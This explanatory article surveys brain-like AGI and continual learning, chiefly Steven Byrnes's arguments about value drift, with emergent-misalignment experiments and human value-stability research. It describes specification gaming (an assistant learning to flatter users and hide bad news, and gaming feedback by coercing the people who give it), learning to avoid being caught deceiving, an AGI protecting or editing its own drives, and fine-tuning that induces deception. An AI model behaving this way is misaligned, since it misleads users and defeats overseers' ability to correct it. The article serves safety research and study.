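# Brain-like AGI that never stops learning, and what this means for its safety

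## What it means for an AI to learn throughout its life

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical kind of artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that could do the full range of intellectual work people do). It would learn and choose by the same broad principles as the human brain. It interests AI safety researchers largely because brains, unlike most AI products, keep changing what they know and want for as long as they live. Companies today train an AI model, test it and release it in a finished form. A brain-like AGI would keep changing, so test results would apply only to the system as it was on the day of the test.

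Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher who has written a long series of posts on how such a system might work and go wrong. He doubts that today's language models will scale to general intelligence, and expects researchers to converge on the brain's broad design instead. Byrnes's *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* puts superintelligent brain-like AGI 5 to 25 years away, but allows that it might come sooner or take longer.

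### The learning subsystem and the steering subsystem

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts, a division that an essay in the magazine Asterisk explains for general readers. The learning subsystem is the larger part, mainly the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. It produces little of use at birth and learns its content from scratch through experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate. It runs the reflexes an animal needs from the start and supplies the signals that train the learning subsystem. In a brain-like AGI, programmers would write most of the steering subsystem by hand.

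The world model is the learning subsystem's knowledge of how things are and what leads to what. The reward function, which is part of the steering subsystem, is a fixed rule that scores what is happening as good or bad. In humans, pain scores badly and eating when hungry scores well. The learning subsystem uses a long history of these scores to estimate how good a given thing or plan is. These estimates are the system's learned values, meaning what it has come to want or avoid. An artificial neural network stores both the world model and the learned values in its weights, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly one unit influences another. The rough equivalent in a brain is the strength of the connections between neurons.

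Laughter illustrates how a fixed innate rule can respond to different things as a person learns. According to Asterisk, Byrnes hypothesizes that circuits in the hypothalamus trigger laughter when there are signs of mild danger and no sign of serious trouble. A baby laughs at tickling or peekaboo. An adult laughs at jokes, at surprises and out of nervousness in company, because the learning subsystem has found far more abstract situations that fit the same rule. Similarly, a brain-like AGI's learned values could change greatly while its reward function stayed exactly as its programmers wrote it.

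Neuroscientists and psychologists do not agree on this picture. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker think the cortex has a good deal of innate structure, and Byrnes himself says they would probably reject the idea that it learns from scratch. The Asterisk essay, which is sympathetic, calls the theory far from validated in its details. But it cites a 2023 study of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues that found a disproportionate share of the distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if the brain's evolved detail were concentrated in the steering subsystem, though other theories could probably explain it too. The safety argument can hold even if the cortex has a fair amount of innate structure, as long as much of what the system knows and wants can still change while people are using it.

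### Two beliefs that conflict

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, instead learns before it is released. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides this training into three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge amount of writing; in fine-tuning, it learns from examples of instructions and good responses; in alignment, its developers adjust it using human feedback. They then freeze the weights and release the model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that training and use are separate from then on, so the model does not learn while users talk to it. A government institute that tests for dangerous abilities can therefore examine the same fixed model that the developer plans to release, and its results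 hold until the developer issues an update.

Byrnes illustrates the difference with an example from economics. Suppose a system in training meets two claims that seem to conflict: demand curves usually slope down, and many studies find that minimum wages do not cause unemployment. The system works out a subtler understanding that has room for both, and builds on it afterwards. If a brain-like AGI meets the same claims after release, the same process leads to the same result. In a conventional language model, the conflict changes the weights during training, but after release it changes only the activations, the temporary activity inside the network as it works through a text.

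A continual learner is a system that keeps learning throughout its use, with lasting effects. Byrnes argues that it needs only one solution to the problem of making sense of conflicting evidence, while a frozen model needs two. He considers this a strong point in favor of the brain's design, because that problem is close to the core problem of AGI. He compares a human without continual learning to a patient with complete anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new lasting memories. If a stranger gives the name Fred and a listener uses that name a minute later, Byrnes credits continual learning.

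A reader of the series doubted that last example, noting that sedatives such as Rohypnol stop people from forming long-term memories, yet someone under the drug can apparently still recall a name from a couple of minutes earlier. That suggests the brain has a short-term store, more like the text in a language model's context window, and a separate, slower process, perhaps running mostly in sleep, that later writes the store's contents into the brain's connections. Byrnes replied that the hippocampus probably changes its connections after a single exposure, while the rest of the cortex usually needs several. He conceded that the drug evidence mildly surprised him and that he was unsure of the biochemistry.

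The answer matters less for safety than for neuroscience. If the reader is right, lasting changes come in batches, perhaps nightly, rather than from minute to minute. The system would still keep changing for as long as it ran, so no version would be final. Engineers who copied that arrangement might at least get a regular pause to inspect changes before they took effect.

### Levels of continual learning

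Many AI products fall between a frozen model and a brain. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI systems by what carries past experience into present behavior.

| Level | What carries experience forward | How long the effect lasts | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | No effect | A model that answers each question in isolation |
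| In-context | The text of the current session | Until the session ends | A long chat, or an agent at work on one task |
| Stored memory | A database or files outside the model | Across sessions | Chatbot memory, files of skills for AI agents |
| Changing weights | The model's own weights | Across sessions | Mostly research systems |

The levels can combine, and one definition covers them all. Pacchiardi and colleagues write the system's internal state after turn $t$ of session $s$ as $z_{s,t}$. This state can include earlier conversation, stored notes and the weights. The system draws its response to an input $x$ from the probability distribution $p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t}, x)$. In a frozen system $z$ keeps its starting value, so the distribution depends only on $x$ and is the same for every user. At any other level, the distribution of answers to the same question can be different next month,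 or in a copy that has worked for somebody else.

The definition covers systems that adapt on their own as experience comes in. It leaves out new versions that a developer releases and one-off fine-tuning that a customer requests, because these change the weights only when somebody decides to do so.

Byrnes sets a higher standard for "real" continual learning in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. His examples are the human brain and AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself. Both can start from nothing and reach expert level. They acquire new ways of thinking as well as new facts, each building on what came before, and they can work out things that nobody has shown them. A language model that absorbs a document into a few extra weights would reach the top level in the table but still fall well short of this standard.

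### Where products and research stand in late 2026

Ordinary AI products work at the two middle levels. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that when Claude brings up something from an earlier conversation, it is drawing on a separate database, much as it would on an attached file. The article compares this with the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his skin. In-context learning has grown mainly because context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once, have grown. By January 2026 several companies offered windows of one to two million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro could already hold the equivalent of about 25 novels.

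Some consumer software learns continuously, in a sense. Transformer gives the example of social media algorithms that adjust to each user's interests in real time. Most general-purpose models do not yet work this way. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of old abilities when a network learns new ones.

Google has published two of the better-known attempts to get past it. Its Titans design, from December 2024, attaches a small memory module to a frozen core model, and the module changes its own weights when it meets surprising input. Nested Learning, from November 2025, gives a network fast layers that update at once and slow layers that change little. HOPE, a test model built on this second design, beat standard models on several benchmarks. But HOPE had at most 1.3 billion weights, against an estimated trillion for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and the benchmarks did not test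 whether it could learn new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method probably just makes a model forget a little less. Nested Learning's lead author, Ali Behrouz, doubted that it was enough.

In November 2026, Jiajun Fan and colleagues had a language model edit its own weights. In the main experiment, described in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026), the researchers gave an open model with 27 billion parameters access to its weights and its graded answers to math problems, and let it run itself. The model examined its failures and found an internal direction, a pattern of activity, that separated the answers it had finished from those that hit the length limit. Weakening that direction in its weights raised its accuracy by 6.6 points on 490 problems it had not seen, and a second, independent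 editing session also brought a significant gain. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) describes another test, in which the researchers gave models damaged versions of themselves to repair, and larger models did better. Downes thinks the research paper may mark a turning point, and quotes its claim that the separation between training and use is "a limit of our tools, not a property of intelligence."

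The experiment shows that a model can usefully rewrite itself without a conventional training run. This is still some way from lifelong learning, because the model edited itself in sessions that researchers had arranged and worked from graded answers, which a brain doesn't have for most of what it learns.

Forecasts have been more optimistic than the results so far. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would get "solved in a satisfying way" during 2026, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in August 2025 that the problem might be easier than it looks. *Continual Learning* (2025), an essay by a researcher in the field, now looks too pessimistic in putting progress on long-term memory storage at effectively zero. A year later there are working demonstrations, though Chen and colleagues, who reviewed the literature up to early 2026,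 still found fundamental difficulties in fitting new knowledge into old.

Not everyone working on AI that keeps learning is trying to imitate the brain. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading figures in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from reward), argued in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that future agents will learn mostly from long streams of their own experience, whereas today's models learn mostly from human writing. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Jessy Lin, a founder of the startup Engram, takes a more incremental view, arguing that notes and long prompts will play a part but that developers underuse training as a way to give models memory. The Astera Institute, a nonprofit, funds explicitly brain-inspired work. According to Asterisk, there is a large overlap between Byrnes's picture and the route to AGI proposed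 by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. Asterisk also names Byrnes and Beren Millidge among the few researchers who have connected such designs to the question of how to give an AI good aims.

### Whether capable AI needs it

Byrnes holds that continual learning is bad for safety but essential for capability. It is bad for safety because an AGI that is trying in good faith to act ethically today may change after six months of new ideas and experiences. It might still be trying to act ethically, but nobody knows how to make sure.

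The second half needs more argument, because a frozen model with good notes can already do a great deal. Byrnes imagines sealing a datacenter full of human-level geniuses off from the world for the equivalent of a hundred years. Humans in that position would develop new sciences and new schools of philosophy. He does not believe that frozen language models would, however long their context windows. He argues that no system of notes could replace the twenty years in which a 15-year-old grows into a world expert.

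Byrnes explains why with a second thought experiment. Developers train a language model on data with all trace of linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices and vectors, removed. Then they put linear algebra textbooks into its context window and ask it hard questions that go beyond the books. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail. The concepts build on one another (nobody can grasp eigenvectors without first grasping matrix multiplication), and the model has only a fixed number of layers in which to build them up each time it produces a token. It starts over on the next token with the same weights, so it is no better at interpreting the textbook or its own notes than before. A human student's brain, by contrast, changes over weeks of study, and sentences that were once gibberish start to make sense to her.

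One commenter accepted that present models would fail this test but disputed that the limit is fundamental. The commenter argued that because every token a model writes is fed back into its first layer, a model could write out what it has understood in a form that its early layers can use quickly, and reinforcement learning could train it to do this better. The commenter added that automating AI research might not require as much new understanding, since models have already learned the relevant fields' well-developed concepts. Another argued that Byrnes's reasoning, applied ten years earlier, would have ruled out AI that handles eight-hour programming tasks in unfamiliar code. Byrnes answered that such tasks require no real learning from a system trained on billions of lines of code, because it can recombine what it has already learned.

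That answer makes his claim hard to check against everyday performance, since almost any success might count as recombination. The experiment with the missing linear algebra would be a much better test, but nobody had run it when Byrnes proposed it.

Observers disagree about whether continual learning deserves the attention it gets. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of it a "huge huge problem" in 2025, and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, agreed. But Transformer quotes Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning "for free", and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought that models without continual learning could still transform the world. Mowshowitz's view is compatible with Byrnes's, because a technology can transform an economy without being able to found new sciences on its own.

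Safety depends a good deal on where a system stores what it learns. If Lambert is right, very capable systems might keep their weights frozen and store what they learn as text, which people can at least read. Byrnes expects the most capable systems to store it in weights that nobody can read directly. He accepts that developers might find another design with similar abilities, but he expects it to bring the same problems, because any system that can keep forming new ideas after release can also form new ideas about what to do.

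## How experience changes what the system wants

Byrnes compares the problem to that of a new president who wants to serve her people and worries that power will corrupt her. She has no sure way to control what she will want later. She can give an honest accountant her bank passwords, with instructions to turn her in if anything looks wrong, and meet regularly with a level-headed friend. Measures like these might help a little, mostly against temptations she anticipated.

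The programmers of a brain-like AGI would have the same worry about their system. Value drift, meaning any change over time in what a system wants, could come from rewards, new knowledge, the system's reflection on its own goals, or a change to the reward function.

### Learning from reward

Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) describes two learning algorithms that run side by side throughout life. One updates the world model. Someone who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda has learned a fact and wants the same things as before. The other updates desires. Someone who tries a new activity and enjoys it will want to do it again, and someone who becomes depressed may stop enjoying an old activity and lose the desire for it. Byrnes thinks this second algorithm is something like temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning. Its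 simplest form is

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Here $V(s)$ is the learned value of a situation $s$, the system's current estimate of how good it is to be there. The system moves from $s$ to a new situation $s'$, with learned value $V(s')$, and receives a reward $r$ from the reward function. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. So $r + \gamma V(s')$ is a new estimate of the value of $s$ that uses slightly more information than the old one, and the bracket is the gap between the two. The learning rate $\alpha$, also between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap the system closes in one step. The arrow means the result replaces the old $V(s)$.

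Suppose an activity has a learned value of 0 and always ends in a reward of 1, with nothing of value afterwards, and let $\alpha = 0.1$. Each try closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the learned value and the reward, so the first try raises the value to 0.1 and the second raises it to 0.19. After $n$ tries the value is $1 - 0.9^n$, which is about 0.65 after ten tries and more than 0.99 after fifty. The $\gamma V(s')$ term also passes value backward to whatever reliably comes before a reward, so a mouse comes to like the smell of cheese because eating cheese tends to follow.

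The rule pulls each learned value toward the rewards the system actually gets, including any the programmers would regard as mistakes. Suppose an assistant receives a reward of 1 whenever a user approves of its report, and users approve of 70% of its candid reports but 90% of the flattering ones that hide bad news. The learned values will end up near 0.7 and 0.9, and the assistant will prefer to flatter. More experience would make those estimates more accurate and the preference more reliable. Scoring well on a reward function in ways its designers did not intend is called specification gaming, and here it results from learning that works properly.

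A brain-like AGI would also apply its learned values to plans it has only imagined, so it need not discover a trick by accident. If human feedback is part of the reward, Byrnes suggests, a capable enough system could get good feedback by kidnapping the families of the people who give it. He invites readers to write source code for a reward function that would make an AI care about human well-being, and expects he could describe how an AI would game whatever they write.

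Byrnes doubts that a system would learn the intended value before the loopholes, as one might hope if the intended value were simpler. He is fairly sure that it would learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading". Both require a model of what the other person believes, but getting caught is more directly connected to the other person's visible annoyance. If he is right, switching off value updates early would preserve the wrong value.

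The reward function strongly affects where this learning leads. Byrnes imagines an AGI in a lab that breaks small rules without anyone noticing, gets what it wants, and gradually acquires a general taste for breaking rules unnoticed. He then imagines himself in a similar position, with an all-powerful being offering him benefits in exchange for harming intelligent aliens he will never meet. The terms worsen each day, and by day ten he is offered a small bubble tea for his spouse for vaporizing a planet of billions. He would refuse, because the thought of their suffering is as unpleasant to him as a stubbed toe. Unlike the AGI's reward function, which responds only to outward behavior and its results, his innate one responds to what he is thinking.

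A commenter guessed that at least 1 to 5% of people would keep accepting the offers, and thought that policing and people's need for one another explained more of human decency than Byrnes acknowledged. Byrnes agreed. He uses human kindness to show that a reward function of this kind is possible, and makes no claim about how common kindness is.

A system may also never come to want to game its reward. Byrnes does not want to take cocaine, although it would presumably score very well on his innate reward function. The learning rule changes a value only after a reward arrives, so a person who stays away from a drug does not acquire the craving. But a system working in the world will receive many rewards that nobody chose for their effect on its character. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), which is about language-model agents, compares this to human jobs, where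 people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time and people in sales often become better at manipulation.

### New knowledge

Learned values attach to concepts in the world model, so new knowledge can change what a system does even if its desires stay equally strong. In 2023, Byrnes proposed that programmers find the concept "human flourishing" in an AGI's world model and make it by far the strongest desire. He has since become more pessimistic about this plan. He worries that a concept is a loose bundle of associations that agree in familiar situations but can conflict in unfamiliar ones. For example, if an AI values being helpful and deferential, those values could conflict when it decides whether to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith, and new technology would produce stranger cases.

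Concept extrapolation is the extension of an old concept to new cases. An ontological shift is a more drastic change to the basic categories a system uses to describe the world. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives the example of an AI that values the welfare of conscious beings and later concludes that consciousness, as people ordinarily conceive of it, does not exist. The AI might go on caring about the ordinary concept, transfer that value to something else in its new picture of the world, or decide that nothing matters.

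Byrnes says the outcome would depend on the exact code. The AGI might form a preference more or less at random. It might dislike every unfamiliar option and do nothing. Or it might replace the confused old concept with new ones, which would start with a neutral value, so the AGI would become indifferent to people.

He also thinks a kind of illusion makes people underestimate the difficulty. When a person asks whether some odd future counts as human flourishing, she imagines it from several angles and notices how it feels, so her answer draws on all of her moral instincts. An AGI without those instincts could only check how well the future matches a stored pattern.

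Beren Millidge replied that this contrast might not hold, because Claude can already reason about fairly unfamiliar cases from moral intuitions, even if those come from an inscrutable mixture of human writing and later training. He added that much of human morality comes from culture, since for most of history hardly anyone objected to slavery, even among people who saw slaves suffer every day. He also doubted that humans extrapolate especially well, since an ancient Egyptian would probably think that modern people badly neglect the worship of Ra.

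Byrnes conceded that he might have been thinking about the illusion "kinda wrong". He still expects trouble, because he attributes the good behavior of language models mainly to their imitation of human writing, and he doesn't expect brain-like AGI to learn that way. He leans toward expecting blatant failures rather than subtle philosophical errors, but calls this a vibe and says he doesn't have much of an argument for it.

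### Reflection

A system can also change its values by thinking about them. The AI researcher Richard Ngo uses the term "value systematization" for the process in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. In his main example, utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people but come to care mostly about maximizing welfare, a goal that accounts for many of those intuitions and gives clear answers where they gave none. Ngo compares this to relativity replacing older theories in physics. The results can be admirable, as when people extend their concern to animals, or monstrous, as when someone concludes that the way to end all suffering is to kill everyone.

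An AI could in principle think hard about how to do a task and never ask whether the task is worth doing. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that AIs will have the habit of questioning goals, because planning already involves asking whether a subgoal is worth pursuing, though it is less clear that they would question their top-level goals. Several things could lead them to do so. An AI that aims to be helpful, harmless and honest will meet cases where it can't be all three, and might respond by ranking one above the others. Developers may ask for reflection, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude, which expresses the hope that Claude will examine and endorse its core values. A philosophical discovery could also prompt an AI to question its goals. Derek Parfit, for example, came to believe that personal identity consists of nothing beyond psychological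 continuity, and inferred that it makes no sense to care greatly about one's own future and not at all about other people's.

A continual learner would keep its conclusions, and could start its next round of reflection from there.

In a brain-like system, a conclusion in the world model is only a belief until the learned values change to match it. Millidge thinks that culture and deliberate reasoning can cause this change, and that some people now feel utilitarian ideas viscerally because long exposure has moved those ideas from the world model into the learned values. Byrnes thinks that innate drives matter more. Utilitarian compassion draws on ordinary compassion, just as xenophobia draws on other instincts, but no movement campaigns for trees to have an even number of leaves, because no innate drive supports that goal. If Byrnes is right, the reward function limits where reflection can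 lead. Those limits are wide, though, since human instincts can support both utilitarianism and xenophobia, and he allows that the end point may be underdetermined.

### Changes to the reward function

The reward function could also change. A broken sensor or a corrupted line of code might alter what counts as rewarding, and programmers might revise the function after release or build in a timed change, much as puberty alters human drives. The temporal-difference rule would then update the learned values in response. If the activity that reached a value of 0.65 stopped producing any reward, its value would fall to about 0.23 after ten more tries.

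People already edit their innate drives to some extent. Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) cites Ozempic for hunger, Adderall for attention and hormonal birth control for reproduction. Editing drives would be much easier for an AGI with access to its own code than brain surgery is for humans. Byrnes expects that an AGI would by default protect its desires from change, since a changed system would no longer work toward its present goals. But the same motive can favor editing a drive that interferes with those goals, much as a dieter takes Ozempic to curb hunger.

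### The "sharp left turn"

Each kind of drift gets worse as the system moves further from the situations its designers had in mind, and Byrnes argues that a system that learns autonomously will move away from them on its own. Like the geniuses in his sealed datacenter, it would produce ideas, keep the ones that make sense and build on those without any new data, so it would keep discovering options its designers never considered. Because the system's own learning causes this distribution shift (a change in the situations it meets), the designers could not prevent it by keeping the outside world constant.

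The argument develops a warning by Nate Soares, who wrote in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that an AI's capabilities would generalize better than its alignment, meaning its good aims. He called the moment when this gap opens the "sharp left turn". His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky reasoned that failed predictions correct wrong beliefs, but nothing in the world corrects wrong values in the same way. Both men cited human evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who invented condoms to avoid pregnancy.

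Byrnes finds evolution a poor analogy for AI development, so he instead imagines a demigod named Ev who designs human beings 100,000 years ago. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and sensible innate drives, such as a taste for sugar and an aversion to injury. She tests them in Africa, where they behave in ways that spread their genes. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, astrology, video games and fentanyl. The drives are the same, but people have built a world where they can satisfy them far more directly than she expected. AGI programmers would be in Ev's position. Some writers, including Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, think Ev should be fairly pleased, because people still have children and have not gone extinct. Byrnes replies that her surprise is what matters, since she is fictional and can be given any goals.

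Quintin Pope had already criticized the analogy with evolution in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023). He argues that human abilities took off because culture let people pass on what they learned. A brain that updates twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in twenty years, and before culture, nearly everything it learned was lost at death. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 now passes to the next generation, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than evolution. AI developers do not discard their models' learning on anything like that scale, so he sees no reason to expect a similar jump.

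Pope also argues that ancient and modern humans are separate training runs with different results, because people learn from reward all their lives. On this view, modern people are not an example of values failing in a new environment. This is a good objection to the argument from evolution, but it offers little reassurance about the safety of a lifelong learner. It implies that one innate reward function can produce very different values in different surroundings, and a brain-like AGI would pass through many surroundings within a single run.

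Millidge goes further and argues the opposite of Soares in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), because judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and small children know what they want long before they can get it. The reward models that developers use to train language models are often small additions to a much larger network. An AI that is unsure whether something is good can also assume that it is bad. Byrnes offers himself as an example, since he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. Millidge cautions that a powerful system that optimizes directly against a weaker reward model may find that model's flaws, and he admits that he does not fully understand how to instill values in a system that relies partly on learned habits.

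Byrnes accepts that an AI could understand what people want, but asks whether its motivation to act on that understanding would survive repeated changes to its ideas and options. If people reviewed every new idea, they could correct the AI as it went along. He thinks much of the optimism about AI comes from people using today's models this way, but he expects developers to build systems that don't wait for review. A commenter objected that language models learn from millions of anecdotes, court decisions and works of philosophy, a far more detailed specification than Ev's handful of drives. Byrnes answered that nobody can settle the matter by observing models that have not yet gone through such a transition.

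Byrnes has the stronger argument for brain-like systems. In his design, the learned values follow the reward function, and the world model could contain a perfect understanding of human wishes without affecting those values. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* makes a related argument about neural networks in general. It says that training favors simple solutions, which helps competence carry over to new situations much more than it helps good values carry over, even in an AI that knows what its supervisors want.

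The experimental evidence is more limited. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports on models that were given documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI partway through training. Both kinds of document affected the models' behavior on tests that resembled the documents, but both effects faded on more realistic tests.

### Emergent misalignment in language models

Pope thought AI progress was riskier when AIs keep refining their own training data, because feedback loops could carry them away from human values. He considered the risk manageable because, he wrote, training a model to do something in one circumstance mainly makes it do similar things in similar circumstances.

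In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found an exception, now called emergent misalignment. After they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes, the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions answers that told users to electrocute themselves and answers that called for the eradication of humanity. The rate of harmful answers was 20% on eight questions that the researchers had selected and 6% on 48 that they had fixed in advance, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). The broad effect largely disappeared when Betley's team presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, so the code alone could not explain it.

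Other material can have a stronger effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

The most systematic measurements come from Domingues and colleagues, who fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behavior. They used 3,202 test items, leaving out those on the subject of the training. They scored each change as a share of the largest possible increase. If $r$ is the rate of a behavior before fine-tuning and $r'$ the rate afterwards, the score is $(r' - r)/(1 - r)$, so a rise from 40% to 70% scores 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Control models trained on good answers to the same prompts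 scored near zero. Deception rose most consistently, even in Gemma-4-31B, which scored 0.425 on deception but only 0.079 overall.

These figures have some weaknesses. Ministral also lost nearly seven points on tests of ability, so part of its score may reflect incompetence. Qwen3.8's immunity may be an artifact of the fine-tuning method, which left an important part of its unusual architecture unchanged. The researchers ran each combination only once.

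The original result also depends on the model and the test. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a misaligned-answer rate of 0.00 on Betley's eight questions, although discrimination rose on other tests. Nadaf trained a 14-billion-parameter model and got 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers with insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% with the security-course version, whereas in the original result insecure code had the higher rate.

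Nadaf found evidence of a mechanism. He had the model process the same responses once after a description of the speaker as reckless and again after a description of the speaker as cautious, and recorded the difference in its internal activity. In four unrelated subjects, the differences lay largely along the same few directions, which were present before any harmful training. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning on bad data cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. Adding them to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. This suggests that bad examples shift the model's representation of the kind of speaker it is producing, and that it uses this representation whatever the topic. However, the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior in the training data, so it may have worked partly by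 preventing learning. In a result that fits this interpretation, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how badly it would answer particular questions afterward.

Only one of these experiments resembles a life of changing experience. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. In the original dataset, the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. About 40 good examples sharply reduced the misalignment, and the model stayed well behaved through the second round of bad advice. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round could misalign the model again. This is worrying for a system that never stops learning, because an incidental feature of its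 experience, such as the length of an answer, could determine whether a lesson lasts.

*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that harmful answers in a model's context window can have a similar effect without any change to the weights. It also reports that presenting those answers as demonstrations to follow raised broad misalignment by 30 points in finance and 31.6 points in sports. A product that stores notes and reloads them later could therefore bring the problem back session after session.

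It is uncertain how much of this would apply to a brain-like AGI. Language models learn from human writing to imitate many kinds of speakers, including reckless ones, and a little fine-tuning may be enough to switch between them. A system that did not learn by imitation might not have these speakers to switch between. Its reward function would also keep operating after it learned something harmful, which might correct the damage or reinforce it.

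The more general finding, that a narrow lesson can have broad effects, seems more likely to transfer. In the worked example of the temporal-difference rule, the activity had its own value, which changed independently of everything else. A real system would meet too many situations to store a separate value for each, so it would have to compute values from shared weights. Each reward would then also change the values of other situations that the network represents similarly. These similarities can be hard to predict, since few people would have guessed that GPT-4o represented insecure code as similar to a call for human extinction.

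## How stable human values are, and what changes them suddenly

Humans are the only example we have of a general intelligence that learns for life. Psychologists have tracked the values of thousands of adults for up to 26 years, and neurologists have described patients whose behavior changed within months. These records give some idea of how much to expect a lifelong learner's values to drift and what can change them suddenly.

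### Values over ordinary adult life

Most of the psychological research uses a theory by Shalom Schwartz, who sorts human values into ten types, including benevolence, security, power, hedonism and self-direction. People rate how important each type is to them, or read short portraits of imaginary people and rate how similar each person is to them. The types are arranged in a circle, where neighbors, such as power and achievement, tend to go together and opposites, such as power and concern for all people, tend to conflict. Survey answers are only a rough guide to a person's learned values, which show in how that person acts.

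The usual measure of stability is the correlation between people's scores on two occasions. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same place relative to everyone else, and 0 if the first score doesn't help predict the second. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) used a representative panel of 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, who answered seven times between 2008 and 2020. Averaged over nine values, the correlation was 0.53 between consecutive waves and 0.44 between the first wave and the last.

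A correlation of 0.53 sounds like a lot of change, but much of the shortfall is probably noise from passing moods, hasty answers and coarse scales. The gaps between waves ranged from one to three years, and the correlation over the last three-year gap (0.525) was almost the same as over the first one-year gap (0.532). If people's values were really shifting that fast, three years should have made more difference than one. A standard correction separates the two effects:

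$$r_{\text{observed}} = \text{reliability} \times r_{\text{true}}$$

Reliability is the correlation two surveys would show if nobody's values had changed in between. If nobody's values changed between 2008 and 2009, reliability is about 0.53, and the true twelve-year correlation is 0.44/0.53, or roughly 0.83. Some people surely did change during that first year, so reliability is higher than 0.53 and the true correlation is lower than 0.83.

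Other panels fit this reading. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, surveyed 270 people in their twenties three times, four years apart, and got average correlations of 0.69 and then 0.77. Those are higher over four years than the Dutch figures over one, even though young adults ought to be the less stable group, so the choice of questionnaire must matter a good deal. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, also found high stability over three years among 3,962 New Zealanders. One might suspect that people just repeat a fixed picture of themselves. But *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values* reports that ratings by other people were no less stable than self-ratings. (Friends can have fixed pictures too, so this only partly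 removes the worry.)

Stability increases with age, at least at first. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid to late adolescence*, correlations between measurements three years apart ranged from 0.30 to 0.56, depending on the value. There is much more evidence on personality traits, meaning how a person typically behaves. *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) combined 152 studies and adjusted every correlation to an interval of 6.7 years. The average was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at age 30 and about 0.74 between 50 and 70. *Personality stability and change* (Bleidorn and colleagues, 2022) added newer studies with 178,503 participants and found little further increase after about age 25. The two reviews' results differ for middle age, but both show that young people change most.

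Correlations don't show changes that everyone shares. If all adults became equally more selfish, the correlation would stay at 1. So researchers also track averages. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, tracked them for 18 years in a group of German peace activists and for 26 years in a sample of the general population. Average values changed until about age 40. Concern for others and the wish for security and tradition rose, while the desire for success and power fell. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* similarly reports a decline in materialism and unmitigated self-interest over three years.

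This drift is welcome, but it isn't clear what drives it. Aging bodies, parenthood, steady jobs and other people's expectations are all possible causes, and a brain-like AGI would have none of them unless someone provided a substitute.

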